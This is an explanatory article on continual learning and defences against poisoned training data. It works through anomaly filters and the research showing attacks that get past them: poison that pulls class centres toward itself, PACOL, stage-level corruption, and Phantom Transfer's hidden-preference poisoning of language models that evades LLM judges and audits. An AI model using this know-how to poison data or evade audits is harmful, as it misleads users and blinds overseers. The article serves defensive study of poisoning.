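# Learning from new data while rejecting poisoned data

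## Why would a system that learns from its users reject some of what they send?

Continual learning is training that continues after a model is first built, using data that arrives over time. Developers usually train a model on a fixed dataset and release it, after which its weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay the same. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing as new data comes in. Training on new data tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the field has traditionally treated continual learning as the problem of preventing this. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the main challenge as a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge).

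A system that learns from its users has good reason to reject some of what they send, because some users want to teach it things that are false or harmful. Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to pick up language from the people who talked to it, and it picked up offensive statements (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*). *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and up or down votes. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the user keeps prompting the model until it gives the false answer they want, then upvotes that answer. Once the provider trains on the votes, other users get the falsehood too.

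Most language models do not yet learn this way. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each user interaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes an exception, Cursor's model for writing and editing code. Each update cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens (word pieces) from users' sessions with the current version. The developers turn users' responses into reward signals, adjust all the weights, test the new version and release it. Cursor also trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept and reject, using data from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

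### How a message ends up in the weights

Suppose an assistant learns every night from the 100,000 messages that users sent it during the day, and twelve of those messages report that a clinic has a new telephone number. The messages would read the same whether patients were passing on a real change or a fraudster had sent all twelve to spread his own number.

Fraudsters already try something close to this on systems that summarise the web. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), a summary labelled "AI generated", reports that Google's AI Overviews repeatedly displayed fraudulent customer support numbers and that victims said they lost money. Gizmodo reports similar findings from the security company Aurascape about scam numbers in Perplexity's answers. The numbers appeared in search answers, and neither account gives evidence that they entered a model's weights.

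In the nightly case they would. Each message is a candidate example, a piece of incoming data that may or may not go into the next update. The system turns it into training text, perhaps a question about the clinic with the new number as the answer. The model assigns a probability to that answer, and training shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction makes the answer more probable. After enough small shifts, the new number comes out when somebody asks. Hu and Duan write a broad family of such updates as

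$$w_t \in \arg\min_{w}\left\{ L(w; D_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}\right\}$$

where $D_t$ is the new data, $w_{t-1}$ the weights before the update and $L$ the average error on the new data. The first term rewards fitting tonight's messages. The second penalises moving away from yesterday's weights, and $H_t$ sets how stiff that penalty is. If $H_t$ grows without limit the weights freeze, and Hu and Duan treat the rejection of a suspect batch as exactly this case. Refusing data is the far end of the scale on which a designer already trades old knowledge against new.

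A system could also update after every message. $D_t$ then holds only one report about the clinic, and the weights change before the second arrives. A nightly update at least puts all twelve reports in one batch, where they can be compared.

This kind of learning does put new facts into a model's weights, but unevenly. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) trained small open models on a stream of short factual claims in groups of 16, with eight training steps per group and a replay of 32 earlier claims to limit forgetting. In one set of runs, the trained models gave the true new facts in 71–79% of cases when the question kept its original wording, but in only 39–41% when the wording changed.

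The assistant can instead save the number as a line of text in a memory store, a database outside the model, and look it up when somebody asks about the clinic. This doesn't change the weights. Most agents built on language models have to adapt in some such way because, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers freeze the weights to avoid the cost and complexity of updating them repeatedly. Researchers have begun to count this as continual learning too, although *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still calls the weights the "canonical carrier" of continual learning.

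Errors are easier to fix in a memory store than in a model's weights, because an operator can read, correct or delete a stored entry. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), once an experience has spread across the weights, its scope is hard to localise, and deleting it or tracing where it came from becomes much harder. If the clinic's new number turns out to be the fraudster's, the operator can delete one entry from a memory store, but a model needs either corrective training or a return to older weights, which also discards whatever honest users have taught it since. Stores also accumulate stale and conflicting entries, which make the right one harder to find, and the operator still has to decide whom to trust. Metales and Grabenheinrich point out that a poisoned store misleads a model when it answers, just as a poisoned stream does when it learns. But a claim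 in the weights remains in the model for every later answer, so accepting it has greater consequences.

### Poison, and the filters against it

Poison is data that somebody puts in the training stream to change the model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, counts both inserting new samples and modifying existing ones as poisoning. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by their aim. Some degrade the model on all inputs, and others change its output on a few chosen ones, as the fraudster's clinic messages would. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In a backdoor version of the clinic fraud, the assistant would give the correct number to everybody except people whose question contained, say, the phrase "repeat prescription", so a tester who never typed that phrase would not notice anything wrong.

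Even without a trigger, testing the updated model is a weak safeguard here. The tests on the code-writing model check for significant regressions, and a general test would miss one wrong telephone number. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried testing unrelated knowledge and found that it slowed learning without filtering out lies, because a lie barely affects any fact other than the one it targets.

Damage from poisoned data can also spread further in a model that learns in stages. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, corrupted the same share of an image dataset in two settings. When the model trained on everything at once, its performance on the other classes held up. When the corrupted images arrived as one stage in a sequence, performance also fell on the stages before and after it.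 They note that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, whereas an attacker may be able to poison an entire small batch in a stream.

Operators try to stop poison with a sanitization filter, a rule that removes suspect examples before the model learns from them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual form. The filter gives each example an anomaly score, a number that measures how much it differs from the reference data. In the simplest version, for a model that sorts examples into classes, the defender averages the examples in each class and scores each one by its distance from its class average. The filter then discards every example whose score is above a threshold, which the defender might set to remove the most anomalous 5% of each class. Filters for text often use other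 scores, such as perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of honest examples it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of poisoned examples it lets through. A stricter threshold can lower the miss rate but can also raise the false positive rate. Researchers often summarize a score's performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Some papers use these terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts normal examples as the "positive" class, so its false positive rate is the share of anomalies that pass as normal, which is the miss rate defined above.

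For the clinic assistant, a 5% cut removes 5,000 messages every night, whether or not anybody attacked. Those 5,000 might include the twelve clinic messages. If the fraudster sent the twelve, the miss rate is zero, and the filter also rejects 4,988 of 99,988 honest messages, a false positive rate of 4.99%. If patients sent them, the false positive rate is 5.00%, almost the same, even though the filter has rejected every message that contained the news.

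### Why the most useful message is the likeliest to go

Koh and colleagues explain such filters from the attacker's side. Poison that resembles the clean data will not change the model much, so the attacker has to send something different, and the defender can discard whatever looks too different. The first step also holds for honest data, which will not change the model much if it resembles the clean data.

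Suppose a language model treats the clinic's telephone number as a single token. If the model gives that token probability $p$, the training loss is $-\ln p$, and training applies a push of $1-p$ to the token's score. If the model already gives the old number probability 0.98, another message repeating it produces a push of 0.02. The new number, at probability 0.001, produces a push of 0.999, about fifty times as large. A filter that rates messages by their loss gives the old number 0.02 and the new one 6.9.

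An honest, correct example is most worth learning from when it is unlike past data, but that is also when a filter is most likely to remove it. A string of random characters is also unlike past data. The model predicts it badly and could learn a lot from it, but nobody gains if it does.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) measured the same tension in assistants that store a user's preferences in memory. An assistant whose memory favoured the most recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes of preference, but 51.6% of poisoning attempts on it also succeeded. An assistant with no personal memory scored zero on both measures, so it was safe from this kind of poisoning but could not learn a user's new preferences.

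The problem extends beyond chatbots. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift over time. An attacker can exploit this retraining by imitating corrupted sensors until the detector no longer flags them. If operators stopped retraining, they would prevent this attack, but the detector would become outdated as the plant changed.

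### Novelty, error and attack

Data can be unusual because it reflects something new, because an honest person made a mistake, or because someone is attacking the system. Any of these can produce a high anomaly score, but each calls for a different response.

A model should learn from honest novelty, which includes any legitimate shift, meaning an honest change in the data because the world, the users or their needs have changed. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses a zebra among horses as an example of an anomaly and a new breed of horse as an example of a novelty. Yang and colleagues observe that anomaly detection tends to treat unusual samples as erroneous, fraudulent or malicious, while novelty detection values them as material for future learning. According to *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), novel samples are typically added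 to the model of what is normal, while samples from outside the distribution are usually discarded. Yet when the unusual thing is a new category, Yang and colleagues give the two tasks the same formal definition, so the detection problem is the same even though the attitude to a sample and its later handling differ. If the system mistakes the clinic's true number for an anomaly, it will keep sending patients to a number that doesn't work.

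Some users make honest errors, as when a patient reports the new number but swaps two digits. The model should not learn the wrong number, and losing the message does no harm. Rejecting it still counts as a false positive, so the raw false positive rate is a poor measure of how much useful learning a filter prevents. Careless patients tend to get different digits wrong while the correct number keeps recurring, so waiting for more reports usually solves the problem. Koh and colleagues make the related point that anomaly detectors are typically well suited to anomalies that arise independently of one another, as from a noisy natural process.

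Discarding bad examples can have side effects, however. When Jackson and colleagues trained the code-writing model, they at first discarded every interaction in which it had issued an invalid command. A discarded interaction could never bring a negative reward, so training came to favour invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. They fixed this by putting the invalid commands back in as negative examples.

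Waiting for more reports can make an attack worse, because the fraudster can send the same wrong number twelve times or twelve hundred times. Koh and colleagues stress that an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that each looks normal beside the others. A defender facing an attack needs to reject the messages, search for others from the same source, and expect the next attempt to take the filter into account. None of these responses is appropriate for a patient who mistyped a digit. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training data that mixes several media, says in its ethics statement that nobody should treat a removal as proof of a contributor's malicious intent.

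A single message is seldom enough to distinguish real new information from poisoned data. Hossain and colleagues imagine an assistant that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations. In week six, it receives a request for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in one kind of meeting, or may be sarcastic after a long answer. The request may also have come from an instruction planted in a document the assistant retrieved. The evidence within that one turn is the same in every case.

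## How do filters decide that an example is suspicious, and does poison look unusual?

An operator who receives 100,000 messages a night cannot read them all, so a sanitization filter has to work by formula. Koh and colleagues reason that poison has to look different from clean data to do real harm. If so, the formula can be an anomaly score, and removing the outliers removes the dangerous poison without the operator needing to know who the attacker is or what the attack is for.

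Koh and colleagues put the procedure in a general form. The operator first computes a summary $\beta$ of the training data, such as the average of each class. Each example then gets an anomaly score $s_\beta(x,y)$, where $x$ holds the example's features (for a text, perhaps its word counts) and $y$ is its class. The operator keeps only the examples in the set

$$\mathcal{F}_\beta=\{(x,y): s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\}$$

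and trains on those. The threshold $\tau_y$ can differ between classes. In their experiments, Koh and colleagues used the same cut for every filter, and removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

### Five ways to score an example

Koh and colleagues chose five filters to cover a broad range of approaches. In the table, $\mu_y$ is the average, or centre, of class $y$, so $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the centres of the two classes. $\theta$ holds the weights of a model trained on the unfiltered data, and $\ell$ is that model's loss. The columns of $V$ are the main directions in which the data varies.

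| Filter | Score | An example scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$ | it lies far from the centre of its class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_1-\mu_{-1})^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | it lies far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres |
| Loss | $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ | a model trained on all the data fits it badly |
| SVD | $\lVert(I-VV^\top)x\rVert_2$ | much of it falls outside the main directions |
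| k-NN | distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour | few other examples lie close to it |

For k-NN they set $k$ to 5. For SVD (singular-value decomposition) they kept just enough directions to bring the approximation error down to 5%.

The L2 score is the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose the clinic has a system that sorts messages into bookings and complaints, and the system represents each message by two counts: how often it contains the word "appointment" and how often it contains "number". Four honest bookings have the counts (2,0), (3,1), (2,1) and (1,2), so their centre is (2,1). The furthest of the four lies 1.41 from it. A patient then sends a long booking that uses each word five times. Its score is

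$$\sqrt{(5-2)^2+(5-1)^2}=\sqrt{9+16}=5$$

Any threshold between 1.41 and 5 removes the long message and keeps the others. The calculation does not depend on whether the message is true.

The slab filter ignores differences unrelated to how the two classes differ. If the centre of the complaints is (2,5), the two centres differ only in the count of "number", so the filter measures only in that direction. A booking with the counts (5,1) then has an L2 score of 3 but a slab score of 0, because only its count of "appointment" is unusual. The long message also has an unusual count of "number", so its slab score is 16, against 4 for the highest of the four ordinary bookings. The loss filter works similarly for a simple model, except that training determines the direction.

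Of the five, the loss filter is the closest to the perplexity filters that operators use on language models, since perplexity is a form of loss. Its score depends on what the scoring model has already learned. The clinic's new telephone number had a loss of 6.9 for a model that knew only the old one. But Koh and colleagues scored examples with a model trained on all the incoming data, including the suspicious examples. If that data held twelve reports of the old number and twelve of the new one, and the model fitted them exactly, each number would have probability 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, a tenth as large. Repeating a claim therefore makes it look normal, whether the reports come from twelve patients or one fraudster. Some training methods also use high loss to find rare groups that a model serves badly, rather than treating it as a warning.

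### Trusted data and the mixed stream

The booking example used the centre of the four honest messages. In practice, the operator doesn't know which messages are honest, so they compute the centre from all of them. Including the long message moves the centre to (2.6, 1.8) and lowers that message's score from 5 to 4. With four such messages instead of one, the centre moves to (3.5, 3). Each long message then scores 2.5, while two of the honest bookings score 3.35 and 2.69. A filter that removes the most anomalous quarter would remove those two bookings and keep all four long messages.

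An attacker needs many messages to pull the centre of a class close enough to the poison to hide it. If poisoned examples make up a share $f$ of the class and all sit at a distance $d$ from the honest centre, including them moves the centre towards them by $fd$, so they are still $(1-f)d$ away from it. At a share of 3%, a score of 5 falls only to 4.85.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compared two versions of a combined L2 and slab filter. One used the true class centres, which no real operator knows, and the other used centres computed from the mixed data. The model was a linear classifier, which sorts examples by a weighted sum of their features. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error stayed at or below 4% with the true centres but rose from 1% to 40% with the mixed centres. On photographs of dogs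 and fish, it rose from 1% to 22% with the mixed centres. The attacker had put almost all the poison in one place, which shifted a class centre and so tilted the line along which the slab filter measures. When the poison amounted to 5% or less, both image datasets stayed safe even with the mixed centres.

With the true centres, Steinhardt and colleagues could also compute an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack, without testing individual attacks. The limit was 7% error for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The calculation assumes that removing outliers barely changes the honest data. That is reasonable for 1s and 7s, which do not change from one night to the next, but it is a poor assumption for a continual learner, because the honest outliers may include the news it most needs to learn. The limit does not cover what the model fails to learn.

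An operator can approximate the trusted version by computing the centres from data vetted before release. Later data, whether poisoned or honest, then cannot shift them. Steinhardt and colleagues mention a fixed filter that accepts only documents made up of approved words. This filter cannot be loosened by poison, but it would reject any document naming a new medicine until somebody updated the list.

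### Poison inside the limits

Filtering with the true centres did not protect every dataset. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 12% to 23% against such a filter by adding only 3% poison. They attribute this to the data's roughly 90,000 word features, many of which have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable. Honest reviews differ from one another in thousands of irrelevant words, so a limit loose enough to admit them also admits a wide range of poisoned ones.

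A year later, Koh and colleagues attacked all five filters. They assumed a strong attacker who knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, but could add no more than 3% poison. They ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage against every one. Their attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% in spam detection on the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The earlier attacks they tested, most of which were designed without considering filters, all failed to get past these defences.

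The filter removed enough emails to have caught all the poison. The Enron training set held 4,137 emails, so 3% poison adds about 124, and a 5% cut of the mixture removes about 213. If the poison passes the filter, nearly all the emails the operator discards are clean.

Koh and colleagues identified two weaknesses in these filters. The L2 and slab filters limit how far any one example can lie from the centre, but a group of examples just inside the limit can still do a lot of damage if they all push the model the same way. The k-NN, SVD and loss filters are vulnerable because poisoned examples help to define what is normal. In a k-NN filter with $k=5$, a poisoned example needs only five close neighbours to get a low score, and those neighbours can be poisoned too. Each of the twelve reports of the clinic's new number would have the other eleven as close neighbours, so a k-NN filter would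 probably pass them all, whoever sent them. Deleting repeated messages would not help much, because an attacker can vary the copies slightly and honest people also repeat one another.

Some of the filters limited the damage. Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change the model as much as they like. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did so on the Enron emails. Removing the k-NN and SVD filters would have made no difference. The damage also depended on the dataset. One of the attacks raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8% with 3% poison but had no appreciable effect on the digits. All these results are for simple linear models. The poisoned examples that passed the filters might still have looked strange to a person, since a set of word counts need not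 correspond to any grammatical sentence.

Koh and colleagues mention in a footnote a further possibility that they left out, which is that an attacker might place poison so that the filter throws out especially good honest data. This happened on a small scale to the two bookings that were rejected because the centre had shifted. Against a continual learner, this alone could be an attack, since someone who wants patients to keep ringing the old number only has to get the correction rejected.

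### Filters tested on continual learners

In the experiments so far, the model trained once on a fixed dataset. Liu and Ditzler (2023) attacked models that learn in stages, using poison meant to make the model forget something it had learned at an earlier stage. They compared two kinds of poison. In the cruder kind, the attacker inserts examples from the earlier stage with wrong labels. In their own method, PACOL, the attacker makes only small changes to the pixels of examples from the current stage, which keep their correct labels.

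They then tested the L2 filter and three others on data with 1% poison, allowing each to remove between 1% and 5% of the data. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data and rejects what falls outside it. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and rejects the examples that are isolated after the fewest splits. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around an example with the density around its neighbours. The table shows the share of the poison each filter removed when it could discard 5% of the data. The filters examined raw pixels for the digits, and the internal activations of a network trained on the first stage for the photographs.

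| Filter | Digits, wrong labels | Digits, PACOL | Photographs, wrong labels | Photographs, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 98.5% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM | 67.1% | 17.9% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest | 76.7% | 6.6% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor | 19.2% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

Discarding 5% of the data at random would remove about 5% of the poison. Against PACOL, three of the four filters did little better than that on the digits, and worse on the photographs. For example, in a stage of 10,000 digit images, 100 of them poisoned, the L2 filter discards 500 images. With the mislabelled poison, 98 of those are poisoned and 402 are honest. With PACOL, only 8 are poisoned and 492 are honest, so the other 92 poisoned images go into the update.

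The exception is the one-class SVM on the photographs, which removed 58% of the PACOL examples. Liu and Ditzler call this result surprising. The same filter caught only 18% on the digits, so an operator could not have known beforehand that it would work on the photographs.

The results on damage give more support to the argument for outlier removal, which predicts that poison resembling clean data does less harm than poison that stands out. Liu and Ditzler also trained a model that limits forgetting by generating imitations of its earlier data and mixing them into each new stage. On rotated digits, its accuracy on the first stage was 93% without poison. With 1% mislabelled poison in later stages, which stood out, accuracy fell to 50%. With 1% PACOL poison, which resembled clean data and was made by an attacker with access to the model, it fell to 87%, and with 5% it fell to 83%. On the photographs,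 1% of either kind lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A patient attacker might accept a weaker poison that gets past the filter night after night, although Liu and Ditzler tested only two poisoned stages in a row.

### When most of a stage is poisoned

Honest data made up most of every stage in those tests. Pawlak and colleagues studied an attack that removes that majority in one stage of a sequence. They corrupted the images with ordinary distortions such as blur. Corrupting only half the classes in the stage did the most damage to later stages, apparently because the model then learned to recognise the distortion instead of the objects.

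In one experiment, Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on ten classes of photographs in five stages of two classes each, and corrupted one class in the third stage. After all five stages, the poison had lowered average accuracy from 62% to 44% on the earlier stages and from 64% to 50% on the later ones.

An outlier filter is badly suited to a stage where much of the data is poisoned, partly because it removes too few images. If half of a 10,000-image stage is poisoned and the filter removes 5%, then 4,500 of the remaining 9,500 images are poisoned even if the filter ranks every poisoned image as more suspicious than every honest one. The ranking will also be far from perfect, because the operator computes it from the stage itself. If an attacker has blurred every image in a class, the class centre is the centre of blurred images, and a sharp honest image would look odd.

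Ordinary testing can miss poison in the same way. Operators usually set aside part of each new stage's data to check the model afterwards. If an attacker has poisoned the stage, the part set aside contains poison too. Pawlak and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on this data looked reasonable. Its accuracy on clean images was much worse, but an operator would not have had those images to test on.

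Poisoned data can be a small share of all the training data but a large share of one stage. In an experiment with 100 classes, the corrupted images made up 5% of all the training data and half of one stage. The attack was much less effective when they made up only 4% of all the data. Because the attacker needs so much poison, an operator can defend against the attack by mixing sources, so that no one supplier provides most of an update. Replaying stored clean examples from earlier stages also weakened the attack, because it made training more like training on all the data at once, where the damage does not spread.

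Holding the weights closer to their earlier values was less reliable. When Pawlak and colleagues made the penalty for changing the weights ten times as strong, poisoning lowered accuracy on later stages by 7.4 points instead of 12.6, but lowered it on earlier stages by 7.1 points instead of 3.1.

Filtering single examples does not work here, so one proposed defense judges the stage as a whole. The operator saves the weights, trains on the new stage, and measures how far the model's activations move in each layer. If they move more sharply than they did during an early stage assumed to be clean, the operator restores the saved weights and skips the new stage. On a test set in which 8% of stages were poisoned, the check caught 80% of the stages in which every class was corrupted and 60% of those in which half the classes were. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the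 second.

Those accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because a check that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The figures imply false alarms on about 7% of clean stages in the first case and 12% in the second. Out of 100 stages, the operator would undo about six poisoned and six clean ones in the first case, and about five poisoned and eleven clean ones in the second. The threshold came from a single clean stage, so another clean stage that differs from it because the world has changed could plausibly trigger the alarm, though Pawlak and colleagues did not test that.

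### Poison in ordinary text

Tests on pictures and word counts don't show whether a filter that can read would do better. A language model can judge the meaning of each candidate example, which none of the five formulas does. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 52,000 prompts with answers, the kind of data developers use to fine-tune assistants. Their poison was meant to give a model a hidden fondness for some target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The poisoned answers were short, ordinary replies to unrelated questions. They seemed to teach the model only to be brief, and Draganov and colleagues had already removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the target.

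Models trained on this data still learned to favour the target. Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 questions about its favourite things and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. GPT-4.1, trained on the poisoned answers with a random 10% removed, named Reagan in 80% of cases, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%.

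The attack survived ten defences that act on the dataset before training, as well as random removal, which served as a control. Some defences compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. Others had a language model judge the answers, or turned each answer into a list of numbers and looked for outliers with methods such as the isolation forest. One had a language model rewrite every answer. Several had help that no real operator would get. One judge, for example, was given a full description of the attack, the target's name and examples of what to look for. Neither the judges nor the word-frequency filters removed more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which they removed clean ones. After the judge with the attack description had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of cases.

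The same filters did well against more obvious poison. They removed every example from a backdoor dataset whose examples carried a strange trigger word, and the fully briefed versions removed every example from a dataset designed to give a model the persona of Hitler. An operator who dropped such filters because of *Phantom Transfer* would let in the attacks they do stop. The new attack gets past them because each of its answers is harmless on its own. A plain falsehood, such as a wrong telephone number in an ordinary sentence, can pass screening for a similar reason.

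The answers the briefed judge removed from the pro-British dataset included a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love" and a list of party supplies with bin liners on it. These phrases may carry a trace of the poison, but many British people write this way, so a filter with that instruction would also remove honest users' writing that contains them.

The result may not apply directly to a system that learns from its users every night. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so a method that looks for outliers within the dataset had no clean majority to compare them with, much as in the single-stage attacks on images. This cannot fully explain the result, because the judges and the word-frequency filters did not depend on such a majority. But Draganov and colleagues also found that the strength of the attack depended on the share of poison in the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned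 and 3,000 clean answers was as potent as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Poison made up 40% of both sets, whereas a fraudster who sends twelve of 100,000 messages contributes only 0.012%.

No defence worked for every target, but some had more effect in particular cases than the overall verdict suggests. Rewriting the answers cut GPT-4.1's rate of naming Stalin from 33% to 8%, and a smaller model's rate of naming Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin in the smaller model, but failed for the other three targets.

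Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers keep filtering data but also use white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, and audit the model after training. They suggest comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is similar to what Pawlak and colleagues did for image models. They also think a robust defence needs records of where each piece of data came from and checks of the dataset as a whole.

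The paper's own audits gave mixed results. When the poisoned models were asked directly about their preferences, a judge model flagged every evaluation as suspicious. It also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a single alarm is weak evidence of poison. Petri, a widely used automated auditing tool, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questioning did substantially worse on a backdoor version, where the fondness appeared only after a mention of Reagan.

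## What happens when a model learns most from what surprises it?

A model can choose what to learn from using the same scores that an outlier filter uses to discard examples. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues did this in *incDFM* with the SVD filter's formula. Their image classifier receives unlabelled batches that mix classes it has already learned with a class it has never seen. The system scores each image against every class it knows, takes the lowest of those scores, and adds the images that rank highest on it to its training data as examples of a new class.

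After the first round, the system uses the images it has already selected to help choose more. It divides an image's distance from the old classes by its distance from the selected images, so it favours images that are unlike the old classes but similar to those already selected. Rios and colleagues add only the clearest cases in each round, because an image from an old class selected by mistake distorts the description of the new class, and the error carries over to later stages. Their batches contained only old and new classes, so anything unusual was worth learning. The same rule would favour the twelve clinic messages, regardless of who sent them.

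Some language models now learn in a similar way. A surprise gate is an update rule that makes a model learn more from inputs it predicts poorly, which are the inputs a loss filter would reject.

### A memory that changes as the model reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small neural network to a language model to act as its long-term memory. This network's weights keep changing while the model reads, so it can hold information from texts too long for the model to process at once. The idea of learning most from surprises comes from psychology, where people remember events better when they violate expectations.

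For each token $x_t$, the model computes a key $k_t$, which works like a label, and a value $v_t$, which is the content stored under that label. The memory $\mathcal{M}$ tries to predict the value from the key, and its loss is the squared error:

$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1};x_t)=\lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert_2^2$$

The gradient of this loss, written $\nabla\ell$, gives the direction and size of the correction that the memory needs. Behrouz and colleagues use it as their measure of surprise. The memory then changes as follows:

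$$\mathcal{M}_t=(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal{M}_{t-1}+S_t,\qquad S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1};x_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the new surprise counts, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much old content the memory discards. The model computes all three from the input.

Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 2, the key is always 1, $\theta=0.1$, $\eta=0.5$, and nothing is forgotten. If the next token has the value 2.1, the gradient is $2(2-2.1)=-0.2$ and the memory moves by 0.02. If the value is 7, the gradient is $-10$ and the memory moves by 1, fifty times as far, to 3. If the token after the 7 has the value 3, it matches the memory's prediction and the gradient is zero, but half of the previous step carries over, so the memory moves to 3.5.

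Behrouz and colleagues added the carry-over because the gradient can become very small after several surprising steps, and the memory would then miss what came next. In the small example, the carry-over also makes one strange token keep changing the memory after it has passed. The rule has no threshold of surprise above which the memory ignores a token. The model could learn during training to set $\theta_t$ low for certain kinds of input, but only those that its training gave it a reason to ignore.

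Behrouz and colleagues describe the memory as contextual, meaning its output depends on the text the model is reading. A poisoned document would therefore distort the model's reading of that document, but not the model that everyone else uses.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of *Titans* comes from learning while it reads. Behrouz and colleagues reported better results than standard models with the same context window. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system in *Titans Revisited* because no public code existed, and found that the memory helped. In predicting which film a user would watch next, it raised the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the list the right film appears, from 0.34 to 0.43. They then froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on news articles. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy changed only in the fourth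 decimal place, and after that it slowly fell. One explanation they suggest is that the frozen parts, which supply the keys and values, no longer matched the changing memory. Their version was small and did not reach the original's figures on one of the tasks, so these results raise doubts about the original claims but do not refute them.

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction of an earlier paper on a related method, reports that a surprise score based on reconstruction error needs a run-in period, so it depends partly on an item's position in the text. Two identical sentences could therefore get different scores.

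Other designs skip most inputs altogether. *AURA* (2026) describes a memory for robots in which a small network determines from the surprise score at each step whether to update the memory. On skipped steps, the memory stays unchanged. Training penalises the network for updating on more than a set share of steps, 15% by default. This limits how often the memory changes, but not how much one very surprising step can change it.

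### A threshold on perplexity

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, apply a surprise gate to the questions users ask. They aim to help a model adapt to a field it knows poorly, such as medicine or agriculture. The model learns only from the text of the questions, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

The system first computes the question's log-perplexity $s$, which is the model's average loss per token. If $s$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the system skips the question. Otherwise it gives the question the weight

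$$w=\lambda\, e^{\,s-\tau}$$

and trains the model to find that question more probable, multiplying the training signal by $w$. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, because Hu and colleagues found that updating all the weights caused more forgetting.

Hu and colleagues argue that learning to predict questions can improve answers because the same weights produce both. An update that makes a question more probable should usually make its answer more probable too. This holds for small updates if the gradients for the question and the answer do not point in opposing directions. They checked 400 batches of question-and-answer pairs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the condition held in 98.75% of them. The argument assumes that the question and answer are related in meaning, and it does not cover messages with false content.

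The researchers chose to favour high-perplexity questions after they sorted the questions by perplexity and trained on different portions. The surprising questions helped more, and training on the most predictable ones could make the model worse. They suggest that the model had little left to learn from predictable questions and might overfit to them.

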